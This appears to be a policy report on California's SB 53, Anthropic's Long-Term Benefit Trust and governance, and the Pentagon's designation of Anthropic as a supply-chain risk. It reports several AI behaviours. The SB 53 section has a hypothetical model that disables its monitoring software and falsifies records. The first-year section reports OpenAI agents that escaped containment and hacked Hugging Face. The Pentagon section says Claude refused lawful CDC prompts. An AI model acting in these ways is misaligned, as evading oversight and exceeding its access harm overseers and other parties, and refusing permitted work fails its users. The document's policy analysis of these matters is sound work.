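Some who commented on the draft thought the comparison with tobacco and oil was unfair because AI companies, unlike cigarette makers, publish safety reports and invite outsiders to attack their models. The final text keeps the comparison but says it is not meant to suggest that AI companies share those industries' motives. Bommasani and colleagues added that it was too early to tell whether the companies' public promises would lead to real accountability.

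One criticism of transparency was that it exposes trade secrets, slows companies down or forces them to speak in violation of the First Amendment. The authors replied that companies already compile most of the information they would disclose, and that courts are more likely to uphold a disclosure rule if it covers plain facts and is not too burdensome. They conceded that developers should have time to fix a specific security hole before anyone publishes it.

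The opposite worry was that transparency achieves too little, since a company can publish a great deal without changing anything. The authors largely agreed, and revised the text to say that each disclosure should serve a definite purpose and that transparency usually needs outside verification to produce accountability.

Others complained that the draft did not define a reportable incident. The final version still has no precise definition, but it puts more emphasis on starting with a narrow one. Commenters disagreed about computing thresholds. The authors moved toward the critics and strengthened the argument against using computing power alone.

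Several people doubted that California had the expertise to oversee AI. The authors listed the question as a topic for further inquiry but did not really answer it. That was probably the most important gap, because a state that checks companies' claims needs staff who can tell whether those claims are true.

### From the report to SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener already had a smaller AI bill, SB 53, before the legislature. On 9 July 2025, three weeks after the working group finished, he expanded it to include transparency rules for the largest AI companies. His *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* credits the group's recommendations. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

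The legislature cited the working group in the text of the law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It adopted some of the group's ideas almost unchanged and dropped others.

| Subject | The working group's advice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety practices | Disclose them publicly | Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and summarize their risk assessments when they release a new model |
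| Training data and effects after release | Disclose more | No requirement |
| Outside testing | Expand it and protect independent researchers | Large developers must describe their approach to outside testing, but need not use it; no safe harbor |
| Whistleblowers | Consider covering contractors and dangers that break no law | Covers such dangers if catastrophic, but only for employees who handle serious safety risks |
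| Incident reports | Mandatory for developers, voluntary for users, narrow at first | Adopted |
| Who is covered | Do not rely on computing power or company size alone; keep the rule adaptable | Computing power decides who is covered, and revenue decides who has the heavier duties; a state department recommends updates each year |

The biggest omission is verification. In July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added annual outside audits, starting in 2030, to carry out the working group's advice, but lawmakers had removed them by September. The committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the changes made to address opponents' concerns. Besides cutting the audits, lawmakers removed contractors from the whistleblower rules, reduced the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

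Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to lobbying by the tech industry. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the policy group ARI, argues that SB 53 holds companies to their own commitments, but that the state has no systematic way to check whether they keep them and must depend on news reports, insider tips and the attorney general's suspicions. This is the criticism most relevant to Cuéllar's report. Newsom said that the bill "does a little, not enough".

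SB 53 may produce fewer tips than its supporters hoped. Winshell (2025) objected in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies for protection. An engineer outside the safety team who sees the company break the law can still use California's general whistleblower statute. But SB 53 does not protect her if she reports a danger that breaks no law, a situation the working group had raised.

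### How SB 53 treats a serious incident

Suppose a company had revenue of $2 billion last year and trained its newest model with 3 × 10²⁶ computing operations. SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later rounds of training. The company is therefore a "frontier developer", and it is also a "large" one because its revenue exceeds $500 million.

On 3 March its engineers discover that the model, while doing ordinary work inside the company, switched off part of the software that monitors it and falsified the records to hide this.

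The law recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident. The first two are loss of control of a model and unauthorized access to its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but these count only if they result in death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. This can count even if nobody is hurt, provided it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

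The company's incident fits the fourth category if it meets that last condition. The company itself first judges whether it does, and reasonable engineers could disagree.

If the incident qualifies, the company has until 18 March, 15 days after discovery, to report it to the California Office of Emergency Services. The company must give the date of the incident, explain why it qualifies, briefly describe what happened and state whether the model was in internal use. If the engineers had seen an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would have had 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority.

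The incident itself carries no fine. But if the company fails to report it, or has broken its own safety framework, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. That is less than five hours' revenue for this company. Anthropic took in $1 million about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026. The risk to a company's reputation is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

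A developer with the same model but only $300 million in revenue would have to file the same report, but the clause on fines covers only large developers, so the law sets no penalty if the smaller company fails to file. The law does not apply to a company whose biggest model took 5 × 10²⁵ operations, however much the company earns.

### The first year

In 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own, escaped the environment meant to contain them and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that, according to California officials, the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. The reason seems to be that, under these definitions, a break-in that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion in damage counts only if the model also deceived its developer in the way the law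 describes.

Wiener blamed the governor for choosing the narrower law over SB 1047. The working group bears some of the responsibility because it had advised starting with a tight definition. But it had also wanted the state to widen the definition as it learned, and an AI system that breaks into another company's computers is a good reason to do so. OpenAI itself called in August for lawmakers to amend SB 53 and "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

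On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to draft recommendations on several ideas left out of SB 53, including mandatory independent verification and broader incident reports. He gave them until 16 November, Moses wrote. California has two newer laws on AI auditors. One creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors and the other creates a registry for anyone who audits AI, but neither requires developers to undergo audits.

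Outsiders cannot yet tell how many incidents companies have reported. The law exempts the reports from public records requests, and the emergency services office does not have to start publishing anonymized summaries until January 2027.

Other states have followed California even as the Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes New York's and Illinois's laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

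### From California to other governments

The working group also urged California to align its rules with those of other states and countries, so that developers would not face conflicting demands. It warned that safety failures could ruin the credibility of American AI just as other countries were deciding whose systems to adopt. Cuéllar can now use that argument to sell Anthropic's systems, since it implies that a careful supplier is a better one.

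Carnegie developed the theme in a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, which lists Cuéllar among its 13 authors. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) predicts that many governments will want assurance that a model has passed appropriate safety tests before they allow its release. They will also want reports when a model causes serious harm within their borders, according to the paper. If this is right, Anthropic will have to satisfy many regulators with overlapping demands.

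The guide calls SB 53 a critical first step that should not be the last. It recommends that California build up its capacity to evaluate models, make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that can fully automate AI research and might then improve very quickly. Carnegie published the guide in November 2026, three months after Cuéllar joined Anthropic, with a note that he had done his part of the work before he left Carnegie.

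### Anthropic's support for the bill

By September 2025 Anthropic was backing SB 53, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the company as a supporter alongside labor and AI safety groups. Two business groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and two tech trade associations opposed it unless it was amended. Cuéllar joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in January 2026.

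The evidence that Cuéllar wrote rules to suit a future employer is weak. He was one of 23 authors, who opened their draft to public comment and finished before Wiener put their recommendations into his bill. They also recommended measures that would have burdened Anthropic more than SB 53 does, such as serious outside testing and legal protection for researchers who probe its models without permission.

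Anthropic's support for the law is easy to explain without Cuéllar. The legislature noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. A law that requires everyone to publish them adds little burden for such a company and prevents its rivals from quietly stopping. David Sacks has argued from the White House that Anthropic favors regulation that suits it, and the same reasoning supports this less flattering view.

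Even if Cuéllar's motives were entirely proper, a more general concern remains. Governments need advice on AI from people who understand it, and the companies under discussion can later offer those people jobs. An adviser who knows this may go easier on the industry without meaning to. Others have made similar moves. Dean Ball, who advised on the Carnegie guide, has since gone to OpenAI, and one of the guide's authors now works at the Office of Emergency Services, where companies send their incident reports.

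## The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Cuéllar left for the job

Before Anthropic hired him, Cuéllar was supposed to help oversee it. From January to August 2026, he served on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of outsiders who choose most of the company's directors. The significance of his move depends on how much power the trustees have. Their formal power is considerable, but the founders and employees can limit it.

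### What the Trust is for

Shareholders in an ordinary company can elect, remove and sue its directors. When Anthropic introduced the Trust in 2023, it argued that these powers push directors to put shareholders' financial interests first. It thought this was a poor fit for AI, which could greatly harm or help people who have no contract with its maker and so cannot bargain with it. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation lets its directors consider those people's interests but does not make the directors answerable to them.

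Anthropic's solution was to have people other than investors pick most of the directors. It wrote an early version, the "Long-Term Benefit Committee", into its investment documents in 2021, then reworked it with outside lawyers. The result is a "purpose trust" under Delaware law, whose trustees serve a stated purpose, in this case the same as the company's, instead of named beneficiaries.

Anthropic expected the trustees to leave ordinary commercial decisions alone and concentrate on extreme risks, for example by making sure managers have an incentive to test a new model for catastrophic dangers even if a rival might release one first. The company called the arrangement an experiment and said it was not ready to present it as an example to others.

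### Who the trustees are and how they choose their successors

The Trust has five seats. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search. Since then, the trustees have elected new members to one-year terms in consultation with the company. They own no stock in the company and receive no share of its profits, and it pays them only for their time and service, as Anthropic explained when Ben Bernanke joined.

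| Trustee | Position when appointed | Time on the Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Since 2023 |
| Jason Matheny | Head of the RAND Corporation, a research organization | 2023 to December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety group | 2023 to April 2024 |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action, a global health charity | 2023 to January 2026 |
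| Zach Robinson | Interim head of Effective Ventures US, a charity | 2023 to January 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank | Since June 2025 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | President of the Carnegie Endowment | January to August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Economist and former chair of the Federal Reserve | Since July 2026 |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist | Since October 2026 |

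Going by these dates, the Trust has not had five members since December 2023. For about eight months of 2026 it had only three.

The company's share prospectus describes the trustees as people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The current four cover some of these areas well. Fontaine worked at the National Security Council and the State Department, and Shah has spent years in global health. But nobody has replaced Christiano, whose career was in AI safety. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

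### How one class of shares led to a board majority

The trustees' power comes from Class T shares, which only the Trust holds. These shares pay nothing and carry no vote on most company business, but they let the trustees elect and remove a set number of directors.

The trustees were to elect one of Anthropic's five directors at first, then two, and eventually three, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Each step depended on time passing or on how much money the company had raised, and the Trust was to elect a majority within four years in any case. The board has since expanded to seven seats, and the Trust fills four of them.

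The trustees chose Jay Kreps, a software executive, for Anthropic's board in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Chris Liddell followed in February 2026. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined that spring, which gave directors chosen by the Trust a majority of the board, according to *Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints Vas Narasimhan to Board of Directors*.

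The majority ended in May, when Kreps resigned and left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, presumed that Kreps had a conflict of interest and pointed out that the company's charter at the time let the chief executive break a tied vote. So while the seat was empty, Dario Amodei could break any tie between the two groups, unless he had a conflict himself. The seat was still vacant in late October, although the trustees have the right to a majority and could have restored it by naming one director.

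### What the company must tell the trustees

The Class T shares also entitle the Trust to advance notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company. According to loops, these include transferring a sufficiently capable AI model to somebody else, or transferring a majority of the shares. The advance notice is presumably meant to let the trustees try to stop a plan they dislike through the directors they elect.

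Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the Trust can block important company decisions. In its own 2023 account, Anthropic mentions only a right to notice, which is much weaker than a veto.

The trustees also advise the board and management, especially on AI's risks and its effects on society. Most of this advice is private, but *Anthropic's 2026 Public Benefit Report*, the first in a planned annual series, ends with a commentary from the Trust.

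### The founders' votes and the employees' votes

Anthropic reorganized its voting shares for the November share sale. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the securities filing that contains the prospectus, the seven co-founders together hold a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Those matters include electing the three directors whom the Trust does not choose. Ordinary investors get one vote per share, and the business partners who hold Class N shares get none. If the founders cannot reach a majority among themselves, their votes are divided in the same proportions as the ordinary shareholders' votes.

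The founders cannot vote on the Trust's four directors, but the board's nominating committee has a check on one of them, the "designated" director. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, when the trustees nominate this director, or remove that person without alleging misconduct, the committee can refuse to approve the decision and send it to a vote of Anthropic's employees.

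If the founders want to release a model that the trustees consider dangerous, and the question reaches a full board, the trustees cannot forbid the release. They can urge their four directors to vote against it, but a director is free to disagree. The trustees can replace three of the four on their own authority. If the fourth, the designated director, sides with the founders, the committee can ask the employees to decide whether that director stays. If the employees say yes, the designated director votes with the founders' three directors, and the release goes ahead by four votes to three.

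Mowshowitz presumably meant this when he wrote that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Because the Trust controls the board, Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules and doesn't need an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee, according to a Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. She is also the board's chair and Cuéllar's boss.

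The Trust should gain power as the founders leave. Once most of them have gone and the Class F share no longer exists, nobody will be guaranteed a majority in the election of the other three directors. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from then on.

### How shareholders can change the Trust

Anthropic expected the trustees to agree on most changes to the Trust with either the board or the other shareholders. But it also included a "failsafe" that lets a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority rises as the Trust gains power. Anthropic reasoned that it might have made mistakes in a new kind of institution and would need a way to correct them.

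Critics thought this might make the Trust meaningless. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that Anthropic had not publicly shown that the Trust could do anything shareholders disliked. The company had not published the trust agreement, so outsiders did not know how large the supermajority had to be or who could vote.

The same complaint was still current in October 2026, when loops could find nothing in the company's charter that let shareholders override the Trust and inferred that the rule must be in the unpublished agreement. loops also found references to a private "Voting Agreement" that the Trust had joined, which might limit its choice of directors, and urged the company to publish both documents.

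Anthropic has now answered much of this criticism. When it filed for its share sale on 26 October, it attached the trust agreement and a founders' agreement as public exhibits, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. The public had waited three years to see the terms, and investors then had 24 days to study them before trading began. Rijo's summary of the exhibits includes a stockholders' agreement but does not name the Voting Agreement.

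The objection about power is harder to answer by publishing documents, and its strength depends partly on the founders' 50.1%. If their votes count toward the supermajority, outside investors cannot reach it without them, which makes the Trust fairly safe from an investor revolt. It would be less safe if the founders and the large investors both wanted to get rid of it.

### Cuéllar's six months as a trustee

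The Trust announced Cuéllar's appointment on 21 January 2026, together with the departures of Bahl and Robinson, two of its five founding members. Of those five, only Shah remained.

Cuéllar said he was joining because AI was advancing so fast that it urgently needed forms of governance that "marry private sector dynamism with civic responsibility". He praised Anthropic's leaders for considering how their work affects global security, democratic institutions and human welfare, and called the Trust a thoughtful way to keep decisions grounded in the public interest. Shah valued Cuéllar's experience in law and international affairs at a time when AI was becoming a factor in competition between countries.

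Anthropic said at the time that Cuéllar would leave Carnegie in July and return to Stanford to lead the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences, a research institute, and the Knight-Hennessy Scholars Program, which funds graduate students. He seems to have led the center at least briefly, since Anthropic said in August that he had served as its director, but the company did not mention the scholars program.

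The best-documented decision of his time on the Trust is the choice of Narasimhan. There were only three trustees that spring, so Cuéllar's voice counted for a lot. Narasimhan is a physician who has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines. Daniela Amodei said that he had spent years getting powerful technology to people safely in one of the world's most heavily regulated industries, and Shah called him a responsible steward of new science. (Cuéllar already knew something of the company. He had written the 2017 opinion that let a family continue its suit against Novartis over a drug label, the year before Narasimhan became chief executive.)

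Narasimhan later joined the board's safety and risk committee. In October the only other member was Liddell, so both members were directors chosen by the Trust. This gives the Trust's directors some influence over safety even when the full board is tied.

The trustees also brought in Bernanke in July to add expertise on AI's economic effects. They did not fill Kreps's seat on the board. The Pentagon's action against Anthropic and the June export order both happened while Cuéllar was on the Trust, but there is no public account of what the trustees advised about either.

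Cuéllar stepped down from the trust in August to join Anthropic. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported on 21 October that Stubbs had taken one of two empty seats and that the other was Cuéllar's. Cuéllar's seat was still empty a week later, and Anthropic had not named a successor.

### Did the move weaken the Trust's independence?

Trustees help choose the directors who supervise Anthropic's managers. Cuéllar left the trust to work for one of those managers, and he could not have done both jobs properly.

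The potential conflict of interest arose before he resigned. Trustees may not own shares in Anthropic, so that they don't gain from going easy on the company, but a trustee who hopes for a senior job there could still gain from doing so. Executives at technology companies usually receive stock, and the value of Anthropic's was rising fast in 2026. This is a problem even if Cuéllar did nothing wrong, because the remaining trustees now know that such jobs are possible, and anyone who relies on the Trust has some reason to wonder whether that influences their decisions.

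Anthropic did not say in its announcement when it first discussed the post with Cuéllar. The talks probably began while he was still a trustee, since he left the Trust to take the job. Bernanke's appointment came less than five weeks before the announcement. If the talks had started by then, Cuéllar was helping to choose one of the company's overseers while negotiating to work for it.

One defense of the move is that Cuéllar resigned from the Trust. Once he left, he had no vote on its members or on the directors, and his new salary could not influence any decision the trustees made. His public commitment to Stanford in January also makes it unlikely that he joined the Trust as a route into the company. And if trustees could never work for Anthropic afterward, the company might lose good candidates for both roles, though there are surely enough people qualified to be trustees to make such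 a rule workable.

Resignation was necessary, but it protects the Trust only from the day it takes effect. US law generally requires federal officials to stay out of matters that affect a company while they negotiate for a job with it. That remedy would not work well here because everything the trustees do affects Anthropic, so a trustee in Cuéllar's position would have to leave when serious talks began. A waiting period of a year or so between the two jobs would be stricter and would also reduce the temptation.

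There is no sign that Cuéllar's prospects at Anthropic changed any of the Trust's decisions, and anyone who wanted a pliable colleague would have been unlikely to choose Bernanke. Cuéllar's departure may have done more damage. He was the only one of the four trustees who had helped design AI regulation, and he left as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The company amended its charter in September and set out its new voting structure in October. For most of that time the Trust had three members, one of whom had joined in July.

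His new job may give him a small vote on the Trust's decisions. Anthropic planned to issue Class E shares to all its employees except the founders. These shares have no economic value and carry votes on a few limited matters. If the nominating committee ever sends the trustees' choice of the designated director to the employees, Cuéllar would presumably get a vote.

### The earlier departures of Matheny and Christiano

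Two founding trustees had left because of their other work. Anthropic said in 2024 that Matheny had stepped down in December 2023 to rule out any conflict with RAND's policy work. Christiano left in April 2024 to lead AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body set up to test advanced models from companies like Anthropic.

In both cases the worry was mainly about the other institution. RAND's studies of AI policy would have been less credible if RAND's president had helped oversee an AI company, and a government tester should not have ties to a company whose models he tests. Neither man went to work for Anthropic, so their departures didn't raise the question of whether a trustee had been hoping for a job there.

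Matheny left because conflicts might arise, which suggests a standard for Cuéllar's case. By that standard, Cuéllar should have left the Trust as soon as he and Anthropic began to discuss the job seriously. Anthropic could settle whether he did by publishing the date those discussions began.

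## How the Pentagon came to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk

Cuéllar had been a trustee for less than five weeks when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to blacklist Anthropic. The dispute was over two restrictions on the military's use of Claude. The Pentagon had accepted both restrictions for more than a year.

### The contract and its two limits

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic then built a separate version for them, Claude Gov, which is more willing than the commercial model to work with classified material. Pentagon security officials vetted the company for 18 months and gave it a Top Secret clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District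 of California in the company's San Francisco case.

Like all of Anthropic's customers, military customers had to accept a usage policy. Theirs was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and analyzing foreign intelligence. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", meaning weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved.

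These limits existed only in writing. Once Anthropic had handed Claude over to the Pentagon or a main contractor, it could not see what anyone typed, change the model or switch it off. If an officer had used Claude for a banned purpose, the company might never have found out.

### "Any lawful use"

In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give AI to the Pentagon's three million military and civilian staff. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. From 4 December Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language.

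Hegseth meanwhile extended the demand to every AI contract. In an AI strategy issued on 9 January 2026 for the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Pentagon, he ordered officials to add "any lawful use" language within 180 days, because the military needed models free of usage policies that "may limit lawful military applications". He also wrote that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment", which is when a model does not behave as its makers intend. Anthropic's founders had started the company because they believed something close to the opposite.

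The 180 days would have run until early July, but Anthropic got much less time. On 24 February Amodei and Sarah Heck, the company's head of policy, met Hegseth. According to Heck, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but added that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept.

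Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War-era law, to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei (2026) refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. He pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

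### The Pentagon's argument

The Pentagon said it had no intention of using Claude for either of the banned purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, but it objected to a supplier having any say in the matter. Congress and the courts already limit what the armed forces may do, and the president and his commanders answer to the public for what they do within those limits, while a company's executives answer to nobody outside the company for how the country fights. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions.

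Michael told the San Francisco court that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either limit. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander under attack would have to depend on someone in California answering the phone. It is also unclear what a phrase like "mass surveillance" covers in some cases, and nobody wants to argue about those cases during an operation.

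The Pentagon also worried about tampering. In a four-page memo dated 2 March, Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behavior during a war, leaving the military with "a black box controlled by a hostile party". The memo was wrong about deployed models, which Anthropic cannot access. The government's lawyers later relied on a narrower claim, that Anthropic could secretly change a model before delivery to reflect "its moral and policy judgments".

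The narrower claim is harder to dismiss because Anthropic deliberately shapes Claude's values in training, and nobody can fully determine those values by examining the finished model. The government could also point out that in 2025 Claude refused some prompts for lawful work from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive, talking to a software vendor, had questioned Claude's use in a military operation.

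Both incidents are weak evidence that Anthropic would be willing to sabotage anything. The health agency was using the commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the operation, and the company said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026) that it had discussed only technical matters with its industry partners.

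The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test every new model before anyone uses it in operations. The government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hidden. But testing may not catch everything, and Hegseth's January strategy called for deploying new models within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to find a subtle bias.

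In June Trump made the argument general policy. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he told national security agencies to make sure no company could disable or degrade an AI system that US forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. These rules seem a better way to prevent tampering than labeling one company a risk, because they apply to every supplier.

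### Anthropic's argument

Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons because, he said, today's models were not reliable enough to run them and would put American troops and civilians at risk. He called partly autonomous weapons, like those in Ukraine, vital to the defense of democracy, and accepted that fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability, but said it had not accepted.

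A manufacturer that thinks its product is unfit for some purpose has an ordinary reason to say so in the contract. The Pentagon could reply that it can judge for itself whether a weapon works. Anthropic knows more than the Pentagon about how its models fail, but less about the consequences of a failure in battle and the alternatives. The objection that the models are unfit should weaken as they improve.

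Amodei's objection to mass surveillance grows stronger as models improve. US agencies can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little on its own, and no agency has the staff to piece them together for millions of people, but AI could do it automatically for everyone. Amodei argued that if such surveillance is legal, it is only because the law has not caught up with the technology.

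If he is right, a promise to stay within the law does not solve the problem. Trump's June memorandum has the same gap. It bars "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" and requires agencies to respect civil liberties and privacy law, but it does not clearly forbid them from buying the data and using a model to assemble it.

The best answer to Amodei is that Congress should fix the law, because voters can remove its members but not him. But a company does not need a public mandate to decline a sale, and Anthropic never disputed that the Pentagon could decline to buy. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in its Washington case, says the two sides should not work together if they cannot agree on terms. It adds that a real saboteur would have accepted the Pentagon's terms and quietly subverted its systems instead of arguing in public.

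### What rival companies accepted

OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer". Amodei called it "safety theater" in an internal memo that soon leaked, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Pentagon also planned to put Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's xAI, on its classified and unclassified networks, according to the Institute for National Strategic Studies.

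If officials followed Hegseth's January order, any company that signed a new AI contract accepted "any lawful use" terms. That fits his remark that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. The safety layer suggests that OpenAI still tried to keep some technical safeguards. Depending on how those safeguards work, OpenAI's position may have been closer to Anthropic's than it seemed during the dispute.

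### Trump's order and the formal finding

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump posted an order on Truth Social for every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" that wanted the military to obey its terms of service instead of the Constitution, and said its selfishness was putting American lives at risk. He gave the Pentagon and other agencies already using Claude six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help.

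A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with the company.

Agencies began complying the same day. The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, suspended Claude on its AI platform, and the Department of Health and Human Services said it would disable the model. The Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs followed within days. The agency that maintains US nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders, and the State Department switched its chatbot from Claude to OpenAI, according to PPC Land.

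The Pentagon put its reasons in writing only after these announcements. In his memo of 2 March, Michael described a risk that had grown in stages. He said Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law, then asked for a role in approving operations. By his account, the company had also used the talks for its own publicity, become hostile in the press, and finally questioned the use of Claude during active operations.

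Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice of it the next day. That same morning, Michael sent Amodei a new draft of the contract with the comment "I think we are very close here".

It is hard to see why the Pentagon would want a contract with a company it believed might sabotage its systems. The government's lawyers later said the Pentagon feared tampering regardless of its rights under a contract, which makes it hard to argue that officials thought an agreement would remove the risk.

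### What the two statutes allow

Hegseth made the finding under two laws in the U.S. Code. Section 3252, *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*, grew out of concern in Congress in 2010 that the global electronics trade had left military systems open to attack. Congress passed Section 4713, *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*, in 2018 out of concern about Kaspersky, a Russian security software company, and the Chinese telecoms manufacturers Huawei and ZTE.

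| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might do the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What it covers | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, command or weapons | Nearly all information technology, including cloud services |
| Who can use it | The defense secretary and the heads of the Army, Navy and Air Force | The head of any executive agency |
| First step inside the agency | Consult procurement or other relevant officials | Get a joint recommendation from the chief acquisition and information officers |
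| Warning to the supplier | None required | 30 days to respond, unless national security is urgent |

Under either law, the official must state in writing that national security requires shutting the supplier out to lower the supply-chain risk, and that the agency has no milder option it could reasonably use instead. The official must also explain the decision to Congress. Both laws define supply-chain risk as the risk that someone might sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise tamper with it in order to spy on it or disrupt it.

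Michael argued that Anthropic met the definition in Section 3252 because its contract terms gave it an "operational veto". This stretches the definition, because a restriction written openly into a contract is not much like sabotage. The fear that Anthropic would secretly change the model fits the wording better, but there must be some reason to think it would do so. Section 4713 suits the Pentagon's case more easily, because "any person" plainly includes an American company with no foreign ties.

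The requirement to consider milder measures also posed a problem for the Pentagon, which could have ended its own contract with Anthropic at any time or negotiated with its main contractors to remove Claude. The government replied that its ordinary powers would not deal well enough with Anthropic as a subcontractor. Yet it has a procedure for barring a company from federal work, including many subcontracts, which normally gives the company notice and a chance to respond first.

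The Pentagon skipped the 30-day warning in Section 4713 by declaring the matter urgent. Anthropic thought this absurd, because the military would keep using Claude for up to six months. A defender of the decision could answer that the Pentagon had to stop relying on Claude for new work immediately but needed time to replace what it already had.

Anthropic said that, to its knowledge, the government had never used Section 4713 against a supplier before. In August the San Francisco court struck down the Section 3252 designation, and in September an appeals court in Washington upheld the Section 4713 designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

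### The removal order and a contractor's choices

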